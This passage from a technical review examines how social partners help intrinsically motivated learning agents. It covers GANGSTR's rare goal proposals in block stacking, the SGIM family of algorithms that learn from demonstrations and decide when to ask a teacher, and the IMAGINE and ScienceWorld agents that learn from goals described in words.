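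The true number of interventions may be lower, because the paper is ambiguous about what an episode is. It also describes a cycle as the pursuit of one goal through up to ten sub-goals. On that reading, an epoch contains 24 × 50 = 1,200 main goals, and 0.2% of them is 2.4. The partner would then have intervened about 48 times over 20 epochs, each time for up to ten short attempts at sub-goals.

A reasonable estimate of the fewest interventions needed for full success is therefore about 50 to 500, with one or two goals in each. That is a tiny fraction of training, but more than the handful of goals someone might casually suggest. Akakzia similarly describes the thesis's 1,200 episodes as still a significant number.

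### The agent's own rehearsal

The partner also influences many episodes it takes no part in. In an episode without the partner, GANGSTR has a 50% chance of rehearsing instead of sampling goals uniformly as usual. It draws one of the stored pairs at random and pursues the frontier goal and then the beyond goal, just as it would with the partner present.

The partner takes part in 0.2% of episodes, and the agent can spend up to half of the rest, when it is alone, rehearsing the partner's proposals. In an epoch of 12,000 episodes, that allows almost 6,000 rehearsals for 24 social episodes, or about 250 for each one. Reserving about half of all practice for human goals keeps their share from shrinking as the agent's repertoire grows.

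The pseudo-code that Akakzia and colleagues published suggests that the share could be even higher. A rehearsal adds two goals to the agent's list for that round of practice, while an ordinary choice adds one. If both are equally likely, two thirds of the goals that the agent pursues alone could come from the partner. The pseudo-code also has no step that removes a pair once the agent has mastered it, so the agent could keep rehearsing a stack it already builds every time. These figures are upper limits, since the agent has nothing to rehearse until it has failed at a beyond goal.

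The interventions therefore required little from the partner but could take up much of the agent's time. To test whether rehearsal mattered, Akakzia and colleagues trained agents that forgot failed proposals. When 0.2% of episodes were social, these agents did significantly worse than those that rehearsed. When 20% were social, they took longer but eventually reached the same level of success, so frequent interventions can make up for a lack of rehearsal.

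The thesis gives some reason to think that the agent need not reserve as much as half of its practice. As Akakzia describes the revised agent, it puts failed beyond goals in the same store as the arrangements it has discovered, and the pseudo-code has no separate branch for rehearsal. An appendix compares five versions, all with the partner in roughly 7% to 9% of episodes:

- The best version kept failed beyond goals in a separate store and chose its own intermediate goal on the way to each. It discovered about 5,800 arrangements, compared with 4,200 to 4,400 for the others.
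- Storing the partner's pairs, as in the original paper, helped more than storing the beyond goals alone, but only during roughly the first 120,000 episodes.
- The version with one shared store learned significantly more slowly than those with a separate store, though it ended up ahead of the version without rehearsal.
- Without any rehearsal, the agent did worst, and the partner made about 6,500 beyond proposals. The other versions needed between about 950 and 1,900.

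Akakzia acknowledges that the shared store can dilute the partner's goals. Nobody compared these versions at the smallest dose, 0.2%, where the original agent relied most on rehearsal, so it is still unclear how much rehearsal that dose requires.

In some settings, a small share of social episodes works without rehearsal. Akakzia also tested a simpler agent, a point that moves through simulated mazes and doesn't store failed proposals. The partner suggested the centres of maze cells as goals. In a maze with a bottleneck, the agent never left the first room on its own, but with 1% social episodes it reached the others. With 10%, it mastered every goal in two of the mazes. In the most difficult maze, the agent discovered about as many goals with 1% as with 10% or 100%, but it couldn't reach all of them reliably. A position in a maze is a much simpler goal than a stack of five blocks, and the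 agent probably needs fewer attempts once it has found the way.

### Replacing the partner with a better goal sampler

Akakzia and colleagues tried two samplers on the lone agent, one based on learning progress and the other on uncertainty. Neither worked as well as involving a partner in 0.2% of episodes. If a better sampler could produce the same results, there would be little reason to involve a partner.

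The learning-progress sampler even had an advantage on the test, because it grouped the agent's practice goals by the same 11 classes that the researchers later used to score the agent.

The uncertainty sampler used three neural networks trained to estimate how well the agent would do on a goal. Before each episode, it drew 1,000 known goals and favored those on which the networks disagreed. This worked no better than uniform sampling, so uncertainty about a goal is apparently a poor predictor of whether pursuing it leads to new discoveries.

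The thesis also compares agents that return to a known arrangement and then move at random to look for new ones. Akakzia let them choose the starting arrangement uniformly, by how rarely they had visited that region, or by learning progress. All three variants found a few stacks of three but missed the more complex arrangements. According to the thesis, the agents mastered the stack of three and then moved on to other goals, although exploring from that stack would eventually have led them to stacks of four and five.

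The partner has an important advantage in these comparisons because it has a map of arrangements the agent has never seen, and no sampler can extract that information from the agent's own experience. The experiments show that the map is valuable when used sensibly. They don't separate the effect of sending the agent to a useful stepping stone from the effect of telling it what to try next. Testing a partner that makes only frontier proposals and leaves the agent to explore from each one would help distinguish the two.

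Such a map is easy to build for five blocks and much harder for a kitchen. Akakzia and colleagues generated theirs with a program that moves blocks one at a time between columns of an imaginary grid and records every new arrangement. In the thesis, the same procedure produces 12,666 arrangements. That is far fewer than 70,000, so even this map may omit many physically possible arrangements. The readiness scores of Pappalardo and colleagues replace part of the partner's work without such a map, but only for a fixed list of goals.

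### What the agent has to bring

A few proposals can achieve a lot only if the agent can act on them. Akakzia and colleagues removed the map of sub-goals from the agent with 0.2% social episodes, so that it had to attempt every goal directly. Its success fell by more than 45%. Restoring one intermediate step, the last arrangement before the goal, recovered about 25%. With two intermediate steps, average success matched that with complete routes, though the results varied more between runs.

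By these figures, the agent with a partner but no map of its own did worse than the agent with a map but no partner, which was itself behind by more than 30%. This is understandable because, in a social episode, the agent has to get back to the stack of three before its partner proposes the stack of four. The 0.2% result therefore comes from an agent that is already good at returning to goals it has reached before, and it may not hold for one that isn't.

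The thesis shows how much a partner's benefit depends on the agent. The revised agent has a different neural network and five extra facts, which record whether each block is touching the table. It scored 75% alone on a similar test of ten classes and 200 goals, and 87% with the partner in 0.5% of episodes.

### A partner that knew only one route

Akakzia also gave the partner a much smaller map. It contained only the route from no stack to a stack of five, for every choice and order of blocks, which makes 1 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 321 arrangements. The agent decided when to ask for help, and changing how readily it asked led to the different proportions in the table below. The last two columns give the percentage of arrangements the agent had discovered by the end of training, first on the partner's route and then on the larger map of 12,666, which includes the route.

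| Social episodes | Success on test goals | Partner's route | Larger map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 66% | 19% |
| 7% | 93% | 97% | 20% |
| 52% | 92% | 99% | 21% |
| 100% | 81% | 22% | 36% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because the partner used the larger map. The second row is a useful lower limit, since 0.001% of 240,000 episodes is two or three, and these made no difference to the agent's success. Raising the share from 7% to 52% made no difference either.

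The partner's map also influenced which abilities the agent developed. Compared with the lone agent, the agent in the 52% condition discovered about 890 more arrangements on the whole map. About 290 of these, roughly a third, were on the partner's route, which makes up 2.5% of the map. With enough help, the agent also built a stack of two beside a stack of three, which wasn't on the route and which the lone agent failed to build.

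### Extending without redirecting

In the original experiment, the partner chose its proposals to help GANGSTR do what it was designed to do, which is to discover and master as many arrangements as possible. The improvement on stacks of four and five clearly shows that proposals can extend what the agent can do, but the experiment provides no evidence that a few proposals can redirect an agent among goals it could reach anyway. For example, the researchers never measured whether a person could get GANGSTR to build mostly pyramids, and that aim might conflict with the agent's uniform sampling of the arrangements it has discovered.

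The smaller map in the thesis comes closer to this situation because that partner was interested only in tall stacks. But the measurements cover which arrangements the agent discovered and could build on request, not which ones it preferred to practise when left to choose.

A separate set of experiments in the thesis comes closer still. Akakzia trained simulated robots that took between 0% and 100% of their goals from outside. The source was a program that drew from the full range of valid goals, without considering what the robot could already do. In a pick-and-place task, the lone robot mostly left the block on the table. Its success on the program's goals was 63%, and this rose with the proportion of outside goals:

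| Outside goals | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 63% | 74% | 83% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

The sharp contrast with GANGSTR's 0.2% suggests that well-placed proposals can replace a much larger number of arbitrary ones, but it doesn't establish this, because the tasks were different and these robots had no rehearsal mechanism. The effect was smaller in two other tasks. A robot hand turning an egg-shaped object did well at every proportion of outside goals, because almost any finger movement rotates an egg and the hand discovers plenty of goals by itself. When the object was a cube, success stayed at 50% to 53% until outside goals made up half of the total, then rose to 63%.

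In a fourth task, the robot hand had to move its fingers to target positions. Any movement reaches some position, so the hand discovered a wide variety of goals when it trained alone, but it did worst on the positions that the program set. Outside goals reduced this variety and improved the hand's success on the program's goals. They came much closer to redirecting the hand than they did to redirecting the agent in the block experiments, but the smallest proportion tested was 5% of all training, 25 times the proportion that was enough for GANGSTR.

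## Demonstrating goals, and letting the agent decide when to ask

The partner in the block-stacking experiments named a goal and left the agent to work out the movements. A teacher who demonstrates a task can also show the movements. If someone casts a fishing line and the float lands near a rock, a robot watching them could learn where a float can land, how to swing the rod to get it there, or both.

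In emulation, the agent takes the demonstrated result as its goal and tries to reach it with its own movements. In mimicry, it repeats the demonstrated movement without regard to its purpose. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, illustrate the difference with a tennis coach, who can show a player how to hit a backhand, or can ask for the ball in the right-hand corner and let the player choose the shot.

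Mimicry fails when the robot's body or controls differ too much from the teacher's, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. Emulation avoids that problem but doesn't work until the agent has enough movements to draw on. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, therefore had their teacher show a movement together with its result. They also considered teachers who only give feedback, set up a new starting situation, or show how to reach a goal the robot has already chosen. Demonstrations can also pre-train the part of an agent that selects goals.

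The experiments that established this approach date from 2011 to 2021 and relied heavily on simulated or pre-recorded teachers.

### SGIM-D: a demonstration at regular intervals

SGIM-D, short for Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration, adds a teacher to an older algorithm for self-exploration called SAGG-RIAC. The older algorithm divides the space of possible goals into regions and keeps a record of how well the agent has done in each. In the fishing task, a goal is a point on the water, and competence at that goal depends on how far away the float lands:

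$$\gamma = -\min\left(1, \frac{\text{distance from float to goal}}{\text{distance from starting point to goal}}\right).$$

A float that lands 20 cm from a target one metre away scores −0.2. A region's interest is the agent's learning progress there, which SAGG-RIAC measures much as DECSTR does. When a region contains enough attempts, the algorithm splits it in two at the boundary that best separates high interest from low.

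With a teacher present, learning goes as follows.

1. The agent picks a goal, usually in a region where its competence has been changing, and tries out movements. If it has already come close to the goal, it mostly refines what it did before. If not, it mostly moves at random.
2. After a fixed number of movements, the teacher interrupts with a demonstration.
3. The agent finds the settings of its own controls that best reproduce the demonstrated movement. It then performs this movement a few times with small random changes.
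4. It stores these attempts in the same memory as its own and records the demonstrated result as a possible goal.
5. It goes back to choosing goals by progress, now with the new experience included.

The teacher is sure of the agent's attention only in steps 2 to 4. After that, the demonstrated region competes with all the others for practice. The agent practices there more if its competence improves, and gradually moves to other regions if it doesn't. GANGSTR, by contrast, rehearsed the partner's failed proposals whether or not it was improving at them.

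### The fishing rod

The fishing robot is a simulated six-jointed arm holding a rod with a flexible line. It has to learn to place the float anywhere it can reach on the water. In the 2011 version, 24 numbers described each movement. The teacher was a program with 27 demonstrations taken from earlier training runs. It gave one every 150 movements, or about 33 over a run of 5,000.

Those few demonstrations changed where the robot explored more than how precise it was. One patch of water could be reached only with a narrow range of movements, and both random exploration and SAGG-RIAC missed it completely. With demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues' robot explored it thoroughly. This is good evidence that demonstrations can extend what an agent reaches, at least by the weaker standard of occasional success.

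The 2013 version used human demonstrations. One of the researchers, who had no experience of fishing, recorded 127 casts by moving a real robot arm by hand while the simulated arm followed. The robot received one cast every 30 movements, or about 166 over 5,000 movements, so some must have been repeated. Each was chosen from a part of the water that the robot had explored little. A movement now had 25 parameters, four for each joint and one for its duration.

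Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the robot on 358 target points and compared SGIM-D with four other methods. The table lists them from highest to lowest average error.

| Method | What the robot does | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Stores the demonstrations without moving | Highest |
| Random exploration | Tries random movements | Lower |
| SAGG-RIAC | Chooses all its own goals by progress | Well below random exploration |
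| Imitation | Varies the latest demonstration until the next arrives | About the same as SAGG-RIAC |
| SGIM-D | Imitates briefly, then chooses its own goals | Half that of random exploration |

By the end, SGIM-D's error was close to the lowest the simulator allows, since the same movement doesn't always send the float to the same place. Observation did poorly because the robot could not reproduce the human's movements exactly, so the recordings were of little use without practice.

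The number of demonstrations is within the range of 50 to 500 interventions estimated for GANGSTR, but the training was far shorter. Demonstrating once every 30 movements is much more frequent than intervening in 0.2% of episodes, and the comparison doesn't show whether less frequent demonstrations would have been enough. The 2011 result suggests that they might have been, though that teacher had an advantage because it used the robot's own controls and Nguyen and colleagues had picked the demonstrations that gave the most repeatable results.

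### Why the demonstrations helped

When the goal space contains many impossible goals, a demonstration shows the agent where the possible ones are. A companion paper, *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer, 2011), let the robot set goals in an area 20 times larger than before, most of it out of reach, and SGIM-D's advantage over SAGG-RIAC grew.

The 2013 experiment made each side of the square 100 times longer. The reachable part was then at most a ten-thousandth of the whole, so an agent that picked 5,000 goals uniformly at random would on average pick fewer than one it could reach. SAGG-RIAC scattered its goals over the whole square, because it has to try a region several times before it can measure progress there. SGIM-D set its goals around the reachable part and still learned to hit the targets precisely.

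The style of the demonstrated movements mattered too. Nguyen and Oudeyer compared the human's casts with two sets from trained robots, one picked at random and the other for reliability. A robot that only observed did better with the robots' casts, which were easier to reproduce. But SGIM-D learned best from the human's casts, by a small margin over the reliable set. In the human's casts, each joint moved steadily in one direction, and the casts looked like scaled versions of one another, whereas the robots' movements were disorganised. The regular pattern probably made it easier to work out the movements for targets in between. However, the human casts reflect the style of only one person, who had helped design the algorithm.

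Every demonstration in these experiments included both a movement and a result, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the benefit. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a teacher can redirect the robot. Nguyen and Oudeyer suggested that a teacher could in the long run bias the robot towards the areas a user prefers, but their demonstrations were spread evenly over the reachable water. Testing this would have required a teacher who repeatedly cast to the same area.

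### SGIM-ACTS: choosing the goal, the method and the teacher together

A fixed timetable wastes the teacher's effort when the agent is doing well alone, and leaves the agent waiting when it is stuck. The 2011 papers noted that a demonstration would be most useful when the robot had stopped making progress, but used regular intervals to make the methods easier to compare. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018, first published in 2012) lets the agent decide when to ask for a demonstration. Its algorithm is SGIM-ACTS, and ACTS stands for "Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy".

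In every episode, the agent picks a region of goals together with a strategy for learning about it. There are three kinds of strategy:

- **Self-exploration.** The agent sets a goal in the region and tries to reach it with its own movements.
- **Mimicry of a particular teacher.** The agent again sets the goal. The teacher shows the movement in its collection whose result comes closest, and the agent repeats it with small changes.
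- **Emulation of a particular teacher.** The agent watches a demonstration, adopts the result as its goal and looks for its own way to reach it.

After the episode, the agent works out how much closer it can now get to the goal than before, for each movement it tried. It files this progress under the region and the strategy. The interest of a strategy $\sigma$ in a region $R$ is then

$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma) = \frac{\text{mean recent progress with } \sigma \text{ in } R}{\kappa(\sigma)},$$

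where $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy. Nguyen and Oudeyer set it to 1 for self-exploration and 2 for anything involving a teacher. The cost can stand for a teacher's time or willingness to help, but these values were arbitrary.

The agent makes 95% of its choices in proportion to interest, after subtracting the lowest recorded interest from the others. It makes the remaining 5% at random, so that it occasionally tries every strategy. In about a quarter of episodes, it aims near the goal at which it has done worst in the selected region.

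### The ball task and its three teachers

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated one-jointed arm that held a ball. The arm could throw the ball, with a distance and a height as the goal, or place it at a chosen angle. Placing was harder because the arm had to be almost still when it let go. Each movement consisted of seven accelerations and seven durations.

Three programs acted as teachers. Teacher 1 had learned to throw by self-exploration. Teacher 2 was an expert at placing. Teacher 3 gave the same placing demonstrations as Teacher 2, but the learner misread two of the accelerations as their opposites, although it still saw correctly where the ball ended up. The agent had seven strategies: mimicry of each teacher, emulation of each teacher, and self-exploration.

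Before looking at the agent's choices, it helps to know how each teacher's lessons worked when a robot used nothing else.

| Teacher | Mimicry | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, thrower | Helps throwing, poor for placing | Helps throwing, poor for placing |
| 2, placer | Helps placing, poor for throwing | Helps placing, poor for throwing |
| 3, placer, misread | Poor for both | Helps placing, poor for throwing |

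After 8,000 movements, SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error than random exploration, self-exploration or any single teacher. It seldom mimicked Teacher 3 but emulated Teachers 2 and 3 equally often. For placing, it rarely turned to Teacher 1. For throwing, it used self-exploration slightly more than the other strategies, because throwing is easy to learn alone, and it made little use of Teacher 1's expertise. Towards the end, it spent more time on placing, the harder skill.

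The agent learned from its own progress which teachers were good at what, and when it was misreading them, without being told either. Emulation was the safer way to learn from an unfamiliar teacher, since misreading a movement does no harm if the agent ignores it.

The share of self-exploration rose steadily during training. As the agent improved, demonstrations less often brought enough progress to justify their cost, so the agent asked for fewer of them without a preset schedule. But part of the rise may come from the starting point. If an agent tries seven strategies equally often at first, self-exploration starts with a seventh of the episodes, and its lower cost then increases that share. A run with equal costs would have separated these effects, but Nguyen and Oudeyer didn't include one.

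### How much better a teacher has to be

At a cost of 2, a teacher has the higher interest only if

$$\frac{\text{progress with the teacher}}{2} > \text{progress alone},$$

that is, if the teacher brings more than twice the progress of self-exploration. Suppose that self-exploration has recently brought progress of 0.04 in some region. A teacher who brings 0.06 is half as useful again, but has an interest of only 0.03. The teacher draws level at 0.08.

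The agent chooses probabilistically, so falling below the threshold makes requests less frequent but doesn't end them. The next table adds a second teacher, B, who brings no progress. The numbers are invented and cover a single region.

| Teacher A's progress | Teacher A's interest | Episodes with A | Episodes alone | Episodes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
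| 0.12 | 0.06 | 59% | 40% | 2% |

In the top row, Teacher A's share is $0.95 \times 0.03/0.07 + 0.05/3 \approx 0.42$. Teacher B gets only a third of the random choices.

The threshold rises and falls with the agent's own progress. When self-exploration stalls, twice its progress is close to zero, so even a slightly helpful teacher becomes the best option. The agent therefore asks most often when it is stuck, provided it has some evidence that asking works.

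### The power to ignore a teacher

An agent that chooses in this way can largely ignore a teacher. In the ball task, the agent chooses at random among seven strategies 5% of the time, so it would pick a strategy that never brings progress in about one episode in 140.

This protects the agent from bad teaching, whether the teacher is misread or has little to offer. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, a thesis that brings this line of work together, describes an experiment in which one teacher gave varied demonstrations and another kept repeating a few. The agent performed about as well with either, while an agent that picked its strategies at random did worse with the repetitive teacher. A household robot that meets several people, each good at different things, would need a similar ability.

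Letting the agent decide when to ask also makes it harder for a person to steer. An agent that can already place the ball at every angle will hardly ever ask for more demonstrations of the one angle the person prefers. A demonstration that comes too early even counts against the teacher, because the agent records zero progress for that teacher in that region.

The teacher also has less say over the goals. With mimicry, the agent sets the goal, and the teacher only shows a way to reach it. With emulation, the goal comes from the demonstration, but the teacher's freedom depends on how the demonstration is selected. The SGIM-ACTS paper describes the demonstration in one place as the closest match to the agent's request and in another as a random draw from the teacher's collection. If it is the closest match, the agent has in effect chosen the goal, and the teacher can influence it only through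 what the collection contains.

Lowering the cost of asking would restore some of the teacher's influence. At a cost of 0.5, asking the teacher would have the higher interest whenever it brought more than half as much progress as self-exploration. But a demonstration that brings no progress would still have zero interest whatever the cost, because interest is progress divided by cost. For a goal whose demonstrations bring no progress, a person needs a guaranteed share of episodes, which SGIM-D provides through regular interruptions and SGIM-ACTS does not.

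A reasonable compromise, which none of these experiments tested, would be to let the agent request most of its demonstrations and have the person choose a few at fixed times. The agent would get help when it is stuck, and the person could still demonstrate a goal that the agent has given up on.

### Asking how to break a task down

Some tasks need several movements in a row, and demonstrating the whole sequence is a clumsy way to teach them. To draw a line, for example, a robot has to move a pen to one point and then to another. If each basic movement has 14 parameters, as in one set-up in Nguyen's thesis, it takes 28 numbers to specify the two movements but only four to specify the two points on the paper.

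Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut (2019), in *Learning a Set of Interrelated Tasks*, built this idea into an algorithm called SGIM-PB, where PB stands for "Procedure Babbling". A procedure is a sequence of results to produce in order, in practice a pair. The agent replaces each result with the nearest one it has already produced, then performs the movements it remembers for producing those results. Either half of the pair can itself be a procedure, so pairs are enough to build long sequences. The agent moves on to the second result without checking whether it has achieved the first.

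This also lets the agent learn by trying out procedures itself or by asking a teacher how to break a task down. The teacher's answer demonstrates goals without movements, much as GANGSTR's partner did by proposing a stack of three and then a stack of four. However, GANGSTR's partner decided when to step in, whereas SGIM-PB asks only when it expects the answer to help enough to justify asking.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy*, Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tried the algorithm on an industrial robot arm, both simulated and real. The arm could move two objects and touch a table to produce sounds, with the harder tasks built from the easier ones. The algorithm worked better when it could request procedures during training than when it received a batch at the start and could not ask for more, which supports the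 view that the timing of help matters as well as its content.

According to Nguyen, SGIM-PB did better than SGIM-ACTS on the most complex tasks. It learned to ask for movements when a task was simple and for procedures when a task had several steps. On the real arm, it practised the easy tasks for roughly the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds and then turned to the complex ones. It asked for help mostly at the beginning and later worked mainly by itself, as did the agent in the ball task. For the most complex task, it relied heavily on procedures it tried alone. A person who teaches such an agent the parts of a task may therefore not have to demonstrate the whole task.

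The thesis calculates interest by multiplying progress by cost, whereas the SGIM-ACTS paper divides progress by cost. Taken literally, multiplication would make a teacher with a higher cost more attractive, so the factor has to mean something like the teacher's availability. Nguyen acknowledges that the factor has so far been an arbitrary constant. To find out what should determine it, Nguyen proposes studying how people interact with a robot that coaches physical exercise. Nguyen also describes the tasks solved so far as quite simple, and the demonstrations as less natural than the ways people usually communicate.

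### Other reasons to ask

An agent can also base its requests on uncertainty instead of progress. Nguyen's review of related methods includes a 2009 system by Chernova and Veloso that asks for help when it is unsure what to do, and a 2023 method by Kulak and Calinon that asks for the demonstrations it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Such an agent might still ask about a goal on which it has made no progress, where SGIM-ACTS would have nearly stopped asking, but it might also keep asking about things it can't learn. Uncertainty also worked poorly in GANGSTR as a way to choose goals for solitary practice, though deciding when to ask a teacher is a different problem.

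In CLIC, a 2019 system by Fournier and colleagues, demonstrations arrive at a fixed rate, as in SGIM-D, but the agent uses learning progress to choose which task they should cover.

In two newer papers, robots decide which demonstrations to request, but people set the tasks. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), a robot requests a series of demonstrations during training that gradually become harder. This order is meant to help the person as well as the robot. In *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (2025), a robot adapting an existing skill to a new task requests a demonstration from a particular starting position. To simulate an expert on call, the experimenters recorded 30 joystick demonstrations by one person for each of eight tasks and answered each request with the demonstration that started nearest to the requested position.

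*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) goes back to using demonstrations as a source of goals. Its method, Cago, treats a demonstration as a path and counts how often the agent has visited each point along it. The furthest point that the agent reaches regularly is

$$j^* = \max\{\,j : \text{visits to point } j \ge \lambda\,\},$$

where the threshold $\lambda$ might be 100 visits. If a demonstration has 200 points and the agent has passed the 80th at least 100 times but no later point as often, $j^*$ is 80, and the method picks practice goals to suit that level of ability. As the agent improves, the goals move along the path.

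Cago suits steering better than SGIM-ACTS does because the agent follows the person's demonstration at a pace set by its own ability. It can't drop the demonstrated task just because its progress has slowed. But the agent is also less protected from a poor demonstration, since its practice goals lie along whatever path the person showed.

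## Describing goals in words

To demonstrate a task, a person has to know how to do it and take the time to show it. Describing what an agent has just done takes much less knowledge and time. If a robot happens to pick up a red cup, anyone watching can say "you grasped the red cup", even someone who didn't know the robot could do it. An agent that understands the sentence can then try to grasp the red cup again.

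*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent built around goals described in words. The agent never receives an instruction or an outside reward, and everything it knows about words comes from a program's remarks about the agent's behaviour. None of the founding experiments on described goals, which date from 2020 to 2023, used a human partner.

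### From a sentence to a goal

IMAGINE learns in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional world. Each scene holds three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Every object is red, green or blue. The agent can move around, grasp objects and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

An episode goes as follows.

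1. The agent picks a sentence from its repertoire, such as "grasp red lion". At the very start it has no sentences and uses random numbers as its goal.
2. The partner sets up a scene containing whatever the goal requires, and fills the remaining places with random objects.
3. The agent acts.
4. The partner looks at the final scene and describes what the agent achieved, for example "you grasp red door". By default it mentions every true sentence on its list.
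5. The agent drops the word "you" and adds the rest to its repertoire. It stores the final scene as an example of success for each sentence it heard, and as an example of failure for every other sentence the partner has ever used.
6. From these examples, the agent trains a neural network to judge success.
7. It relabels stored experience with goals that this network considers achieved, and trains its policy on the result.

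DECSTR's designers wrote its success test by hand, but IMAGINE has to learn its own. The network gives each object $i$ in the scene a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the agent counts the goal as achieved if any object scores above one half:

$$R(s, g) = 1 \text{ if } r_i(s, g) > 0.5 \text{ for some } i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The same network scores every object, so what the agent learns about "red" from doors also applies to lions.

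In step 5, if the agent already knows "grasp red door" and the partner doesn't say it, the agent records a failure. This is correct when the partner is a program that mentions everything, but if a person didn't bother to mention the door, the agent would wrongly learn that it had failed to grasp it.

### Goals that nobody described

IMAGINE also makes up goals by recombining phrases. It looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by one word and treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, after finding "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can replace "grasp" with "grow" in "grasp green tree" to get "grow green tree", a possible goal that the partner has never mentioned.

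The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which can never happen. Some results don't make sense as sentences. For example, "any" and "blue" are treated as interchangeable because of "grasp any cat" and "grasp blue cat", so "grasp any red thing" becomes "grasp blue red thing".

When the agent knows everything the partner can say, the rule produces 136 new goals:

| Kind of imagined goal | Example | Number |
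|---|---|---|
| Achievable | Grow green tree | 56 |
| Growing furniture | Grow red lamp | 44 |
| Growing food or water | Grow blue water | 12 |
| Positions the partner never names | Go right top | 12 |
| Contradictions | Grasp blue red thing | 12 |

Fewer than half of the goal sentences are useful, and the agent isn't told which ones. It practises them all and judges its own success with the network it trained on other sentences.

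### What the imagined goals changed

Colas and colleagues divided Playground's 256 achievable goals into 192 that the partner could describe and 64 that it never mentioned. They ran each version of the agent ten times. On the 192 described goals, IMAGINE succeeded in 95% of attempts. On the other 64, it succeeded in 76% of attempts if it could imagine goals and 51% if it couldn't.

The 51% measures how well the agent could already handle unfamiliar sentences. If it has learned "red" and "tree" separately, it can usually act on "grasp red tree" without practice. Most of the improvement from imagination was on goals involving plants. Of the 64 test goals, 44 involve growing plants or "living things", so the average mainly reflects this one skill.

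The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. Before the agent imagined any goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, because either one makes an animal grow. But its learned success test correctly counted the goal as reached only when the plant grew. Once the agent began to practise goals such as "grow green tree", it gradually brought water more often. Practising imagined goals therefore extended what the agent could do reliably.

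Recombination can't produce a word the agent has never heard. Eight test goals contain the word "flower", which the partner never used, and the agent did badly on them.

Imagined goals also changed how the agent spent its time. Colas and colleagues counted interactions that an onlooker might take for deliberate, such as carrying water to a plant or a sofa. Agents that imagined goals did both more often than agents that did not, and performed the interactions the partner described about as often.

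When the agent kept only half of its recombined sentences, it still did significantly better on the test goals than an agent without imagination, and practice on the plants it had imagined also helped with those it hadn't. The improvement was no longer significant when Colas and colleagues doubled the number of useless goals by adding random strings of words. The design of the policy mattered even more. A network that took in the whole scene at once, instead of one object at a time, reached 17% on the test goals without imagination and 15% with it.

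### A partner who says less

A partner who describes everything after every episode is unrealistic, so Colas and colleagues also tried partners who said less, with five runs for each. The agents with these partners could all imagine goals. The table compares them with an agent that couldn't imagine goals but had the partner who described everything.

| What the partner does | Success on the 64 test goals |
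|---|---|
| Describes everything, in a random 10% of episodes | About the same |
| Describes everything, but only in the first 10% of episodes | Significantly better |
| Names one success and one failure after every episode | About the same |
| Names one success and one failure after half of the episodes | About the same |

Early descriptions probably work best because they give the agent more time to use what it has learned. The agent encounters nearly all of the partner's sentences within the first few thousand episodes and immediately imagines whatever goals it can from them.

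Even at ten per cent, the partner has to describe about 9,600 episodes, since Colas and colleagues treat 48,000 as the half-way point of a run. That is about twenty times the upper estimate for GANGSTR's partner, and at ten seconds per description it would take a person almost 27 hours. Most of the descriptions add nothing to the repertoire because the agent already knows the sentences. They serve as examples for learning the success test, which GANGSTR had from the start.

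The partner, which was a program, also placed the necessary objects in the scene in every episode, even when it gave no descriptions. The table omits this role. A person doing the same in a real kitchen would have to fetch the objects, which would be impractical for a goal such as growing a lion.

### A partner who says too much

In Playground, a full account was the best kind of feedback. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in ScienceWorld, a text game that simulates elementary-school science. They confined their agent to the kitchen, where it typically has about 800 actions to choose from at each step. A goal is a phrase that must appear word for word in the game's description of the room, such as "a substance called water". The partner had a list of 14 such phrases, chosen to lead towards freezing and boiling water.

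The next table gives average scores out of 100 over ten runs. Hard goals are those for which the agent must first obtain water.

| Version of the agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner mentions only the 14 goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Partner mentions everything achieved | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No descriptions | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Selective partner, rare goals seldom replayed | 50.3 | 17.2 |
| Selective partner, 100 nonsense goals added | 67.7 | 42.0 |
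| Selective partner, better choice and exploration of goals | 87.3 | 76.4 |

With the talkative partner, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many of them descriptions of containers inside other containers. If it draws goals uniformly, one of the 14 comes up about once in 3,600 episodes, which gives seven or eight attempts across all 14 in the planned run of about 27,000 episodes. Teodorescu and colleagues stopped this version halfway, after 400,000 steps, but its score of zero by then leaves little doubt about the problem.

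The two results are compatible because IMAGINE's partner mentioned everything on a list of 192 sentences that someone had already selected, while ScienceWorld's talkative partner had no such list.

The version without descriptions is a less exact comparison. It took its goals from the partner's list and also lacked the agent's special memory for rare goals, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

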